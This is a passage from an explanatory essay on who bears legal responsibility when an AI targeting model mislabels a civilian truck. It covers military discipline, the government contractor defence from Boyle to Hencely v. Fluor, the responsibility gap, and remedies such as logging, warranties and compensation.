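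This leniency makes sense because soldiers often have to decide with poor information. If they risked prison for every reasonable mistake, some would hesitate when hesitation gets other people killed. The result can still be hard for victims' families to accept. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it didn't consider this a war crime because they hadn't known they were attacking a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary punishments, and none faced criminal charges. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul drone strike of 2021.

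The sergeant and the colonel would probably face something similar: a reprimand, the loss of a post, retraining or nothing.

### What commanders answer for

Officers use "command responsibility" broadly to mean that a commander answers to superiors for everything the unit does or fails to do, and can lose the job without having personally done anything wrong. On that basis alone, the general in charge of our division could be relieved of command because of the truck.

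In criminal law, command responsibility has a much narrower meaning. It makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and software can't commit one. If a sergeant and a colonel made a reasonable mistake, their general isn't liable under this doctrine.

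*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 paper on legislative oversight, identifies a further difficulty with weapons that act by themselves. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, judges commanders by what they "should have known". But a machine may act so fast that no warning reaches the commander before the harm is done.

This argument is convincing for the first truck but much less so for the second. Once the division has killed six people because of a load of pipes, a general who leaves the software running unchanged has been warned. A warning can also come years earlier, in a test report. In our case that report existed, but the integrator didn't share it with anyone who could have acted on it.

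The Army buyer is harder to hold accountable than either officer. An official who accepted the model without testing it at dusk might receive a reprimand, and an inspector general or a congressional committee could ask why the test was skipped. But the families could not normally sue that official personally over a decision made at work.

### Suing the United States

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government when its employees' carelessness hurts them, but with many exceptions. One bars claims arising from combatant activities in wartime, and another bars claims arising in a foreign country. A third bars claims over "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve policy judgement, such as choosing a weapon's design. The farm workers' families would face all three exceptions.

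The wounded soldier can't sue the government either. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover injuries that troops suffer in the course of their service. The soldier would not get damages, but would get medical care and perhaps a disability pension without having to prove that anyone was at fault.

That leaves the companies, and the courts have spent almost 40 years working out when they can share the government's protection.

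### The helicopter hatch

The leading case arose from the crash of a Marine helicopter off Virginia Beach during training in April 1983. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but couldn't get out and drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was to blame because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000 from the manufacturer.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices created what lawyers call the government contractor defence. A company is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

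- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the company warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that it is the government's job to weigh safety against combat effectiveness when choosing a military design. If juries could punish companies for following the government's choice, the companies would pass the cost on to taxpayers through higher prices. The third condition exists because companies would otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about risks.

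Scalia also gave two examples in which the defence would fail. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker still has to build it safely. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has shown no interest in which way the hatch opens.

Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that the defence could rest on "a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to see it. That objection is stronger for a trained model than for a hatch, because a defect in a model is harder to see than the direction a hatch opens.

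### From the *Vincennes* to Bagram

Other courts gave companies a second defence, based on the exception for combat. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In *Koohi v. United States*, the closest precedent to our truck example, relatives sued the United States over the crew's conduct and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system over its design. The Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992. It held that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against, even if it attacks them by mistake.

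*Saleh v. Titan* (2009), a case about contractors who had worked as interpreters and interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, went further. The D.C. Circuit held that if a company was integrated into combat activities under military command, people could not bring state-law claims against it over those activities. This rule could protect a company even if it had disobeyed the military, and the Fourth Circuit later adopted it.

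The U.S. Supreme Court ended that in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). On Veterans Day 2016, a Taliban operative who worked under a Fluor contract at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan set off a suicide vest, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. Army investigators mainly blamed Fluor, whose staff had let the man take tools he didn't need and walk around the base unescorted for nearly an hour.

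On 22 April 2026 the justices ruled six to three that Hencely could sue. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the defence in *Boyle* protects a company only when the government told it to do what it is being sued for. Working in a war zone isn't enough. The justices didn't decide whether Fluor was liable, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* (2026), the decision also displaced the rules that the D.C. and Third Circuits had used. The status of *Koohi* is less clear. A claim that attacks the colonel's decision to fire would probably fail, because it still challenges the military's own conduct. A claim that the companies trained the model carelessly or hid its faults might have a better chance.

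What the contract required would then make a great deal of difference:

- If the Army told the integrator to make the model more sensitive, knowing that it would flag more trucks, the integrator did what the Army ordered and should be protected.
- If the contract required the integrator to report known errors and it didn't, the integrator is in much the same position as Fluor.
- If the contract didn't mention the matter, the integrator resembles the maker of the air conditioner and is probably exposed.

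The third situation is less settled than the second, because the Court was dealing with a company that had allegedly broken its instructions.

In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito predicted that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military for letting the bomber onto the base, and would demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. If sued, the integrator would do the same. It would point to the sergeant's 15 seconds and argue that the colonel's approval, not the label, caused the deaths. The human in the loop could become the company's best defence. The government could also withhold the targeting records as state secrets, and a judge might decline to hear a case that required judging military decisions.

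Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were preparing to rethink their prices and approach to risk after the ruling. Robert Wagman, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), advised that a company taking a shortcut must be able to prove the government directed it. That need for proof may be the ruling's most useful effect for the Army, because an integrator that wants written orders before it lowers a threshold will leave a record of who asked for the change.

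Taxpayers may still end up paying, because Public Law 85-804 lets the government agree to cover a contractor's liabilities for unusually hazardous work. Congress could also reverse *Hencely* by statute. It has already given special protection to contractors that carry out atomic weapons tests.

### The Abu Ghraib verdict

One contractor did lose at trial over its work in a war. In November 2024 a Virginia jury ordered CACI, which had supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib, to pay $42 million to three Iraqi former prisoners. Each was to receive $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages (Fortune, 2024). The plaintiffs argued that the interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners, but did not allege that CACI's staff had abused them directly. CACI replied that it had been wrongly associated with the military police's actions for two decades.

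The three plaintiffs have since lost their judgment. They had sued under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners bring claims in American courts for some violations of international law. According to Just Security, only two of their original 20 claims remained by the time of the trial, both under that statute. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026. In June the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims of this kind for modern human rights violations. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that courts may still hear claims over a few eighteenth-century wrongs, such as piracy. The plaintiffs argued that CACI's conduct was comparable to piracy, but the Fourth Circuit disagreed and ordered the case dismissed on 28 August.

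On 30 November they asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement from their lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights. The petition, which follows 18 years of litigation, is pending.

The farm workers' families would lose little from this ruling, because the statute was always unlikely to help them. It covered wrongs such as torture, which are very different from careless labelling. *Hencely* matters far more to them because it concerns ordinary negligence. But Hencely was an American soldier suing under South Carolina law, and a foreign family would first have to establish in court which country's or state's law applied.

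### What counts as a precise specification for a trained model?

The contractor defence in *Boyle* suits a part like a hatch, because an engineer can draw it and an official can approve the drawing. A recognition model's tendency to confuse pipes with rockets emerges from training, not from a drawing, and the official who approves the model may never learn of it.

In *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, Koesters and Lemons, two lawyers at Baker Donelson, think AI companies will struggle to meet all three of *Boyle*'s conditions. Specifications for AI tend to describe what the system should achieve, not how to build it. Whether the system conforms to them is a matter of probability. The company also usually understands better than its customer how the system fails.

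Under the first condition, "Find 90 per cent of launchers" resembles the order for an air conditioner, since it leaves the method to the company. The Army could instead approve the training images, the test results for each kind of vehicle, and the sensitivity setting. In a test with 100 launchers and 1,000 civilian trucks, a model might find 90 launchers and mislabel 10 trucks as launchers at a strict setting, and find 97 launchers and mislabel 40 trucks at a looser one. An officer who sees both results and picks the looser setting has made the kind of trade-off that Scalia had in mind. A lawsuit that blames the company for the 30 extra mislabelled trucks would be challenging the Army's choice.

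The argument that the Army chose the confusion over pipes at dusk is much weaker if its official saw only an overall accuracy figure. The defence should depend on whether someone in the government considered the kind of error that killed people. Courts may be more generous to companies. *Boyle* explicitly allows a company to develop the design and the government to approve it later, so a judge might accept a signature on a long test report without asking whether anyone had read it.

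The second condition is hard to settle because one wrong label proves very little. A contract that allows the model to mislabel 2 per cent of trucks accepts that it will mislabel some. Suppose investigators can find records of only 50 trucks, two of them mislabelled. A model that met the contract's limit would do at least that badly about 26 per cent of the time. If they find 1,000 records with 35 wrong labels, when they would expect about 20, the model very probably falls short. Neither side can prove much without good logs. If the model has been retrained, it may also be unclear whether the Army approved the version that was running.

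The third condition is the easiest to apply to our case. The integrator knew about long loads and didn't tell the Army, so it should lose the defence whatever the specification said. But a company has to disclose only what it knows, so while it has no reason to hide test results, it has a fairly good reason not to run the tests. The Army can address this by requiring the tests in the contract.

Lawyers may also argue about whether a bad label is a design defect. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* reports that lower courts had trouble deciding whether *Boyle* covers manufacturing defects. A flaw that training put into every copy of a model looks like a design defect, while a file corrupted on one truck's computer looks more like a manufacturing defect.

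The Army tends to buy AI as a commercial product, like the stock helicopter in Scalia's example. This weakens the company's claim to share the Army's immunity, because that claim depends on how much the Army specified.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed when a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned of the risk and the machine learned its behaviour later, or the commander if the machine chose the target unpredictably. The machine can't be held responsible either, because punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

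His argument doesn't directly apply to the truck, because a sergeant and a colonel both agreed to the strike. Here, responsibility is spread thinly among many people. The sergeant trusted the model, the colonel trusted the sergeant, the buyer trusted the integrator, and the model maker thought it had done its duty by telling the integrator. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, applies the idea of a gap to such teamwork between people and software.

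The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish expects blame to fall on the nearest human operator rather than disappear, even though that person may have had little control over what happened. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas an operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

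The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand in 2003 fits her description well. The Kabul and Kunduz cases fit less well, since nobody was punished over Kabul and 16 people were punished over Kunduz. The outcome for our sergeant would depend a lot on what evidence the inquiry could find, and it could find fifteen seconds at a screen in a log much more easily than it could find an email between two companies.

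Governments usually answer that commanders always remain responsible. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the countries in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have affirmed that accountability can't be transferred to machines and that these weapons must operate within a responsible human chain of command. This answer works well when a commander has been reckless. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it often picks the wrong target has accepted that risk and can fairly be blamed, like an officer who shells a town with inaccurate guns.

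Holding the commander responsible works less well if everyone was careful. The commander then has to answer to superiors but isn't guilty. The same is true of honest mistakes that involve no AI, so Sparrow's responsibility gap is less specific to machines than he suggests. AI can change how often this happens. An army that buys software it can't inspect, tests it little and gives its officers 15 seconds to decide can make almost every individual mistake look reasonable.

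The remedy is to attach responsibility to earlier decisions. An officer decided that the model was good enough for this division, this country and these lighting conditions. If that officer had to sign off on the model's error rate after seeing the test results, the inquiry could question someone who had months to think instead of seconds.

### What would help, and whom

Logs are the first priority because every other remedy depends on them. In the truck case, investigators would need to replay what the software and the two soldiers saw. They would also need the right to audit the companies' test results and messages, or they would never learn about the warning on long loads. Victims may depend on what investigators find. In *Hencely*, the soldier's case rests heavily on the Army's own report, which called Fluor's complacency and poor supervision "the primary contributing factor" in the attack.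 If the Army keeps such a report secret, as the Pentagon has so far done with the Minab strike, families may not even know which company to sue.

A warranty is a promise about performance that the Army can enforce without proving carelessness, although it compensates the Army and not the families. The integrator might promise that the model would mislabel no more than 2 per cent of trucks in test images held by the Army, and that it would fix serious faults within three days or pay a penalty. Koesters and Lemons note that general-purpose models often come with licences that disclaim warranties. An integrator could therefore promise the Army far more than the model maker has promised the integrator. It would have to charge for that risk, test the model thoroughly or choose a different one, and the Army should welcome the last two.

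The Senate committee's draft defence bill would set up an incident repository to track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. The near misses may be the most valuable part. Suppose that three months before the strike, an analyst in another division had recognised that a suspected launcher was a load of pipes and rejected it as a target. Today the report might go no further than the analyst's own headquarters. With a repository, a tester could have found it, and every unit could have been warned about long loads before anyone died.

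Soldiers will report near misses only if doing so doesn't get them into trouble. Civil aviation keeps much of its safety reporting separate from punishment for this reason, and the Army could do the same, as long as the repository isn't used to hide evidence of crimes. Companies should have to report to it too, a requirement that would have covered the model maker's message to the integrator.

Fraud law provides the harshest remedy. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly or recklessly makes false claims to get government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who exposes the fraud can receive up to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Koesters and Lemons list kinds of statement that could lead to such a case, including claims about accuracy and human-in-the-loop controls. If the integrator assured the Army that it knew of no serious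 errors, both the company and any manager who had read the model maker's warning would have reason to worry about a fraud case.

The law covers only dishonesty and recklessness. A company that honestly overrated its model has not committed fraud, and a vague promise of "industry-leading accuracy" is hard to prove false. The Army would therefore be in a stronger position if it asked companies for exact figures and a signed list of known failures. Here too, any money recovered goes to the government and the whistleblower.

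The families' most realistic hope is a voluntary payment. The Foreign Claims Act, which lets the military settle claims abroad, excludes damage from combat. Congress has separately allowed the Pentagon to make sympathy payments to civilians without admitting fault, but nobody has a right to one. The relatives of those killed on the Iranian airliner lost in court. In 1996, almost eight years after the deaths, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims as part of a settlement with Iran, which had brought a case on their behalf.

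The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes a more dependable arrangement, "war torts", under which a country would owe compensation for serious harm from its autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) agrees with her about the problem but points out that no binding forum exists to enforce the laws of war. Countries that won't agree to binding rules on these weapons are unlikely to create a court that could order them to pay compensation.

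The United States could do something similar without a treaty. The Army could pay whenever its own inquiry found that it had killed civilians by mistake, whether or not software was involved, and then recover the money from any contractor that had broken its contract. Fixed payments might make such deaths seem like an ordinary operating expense, but families now bear nearly all of the cost themselves. At $100,000 for each person killed, the Army would pay $600,000 for the six people in the truck, or 2.5 per cent of the price of one TITAN ground station.
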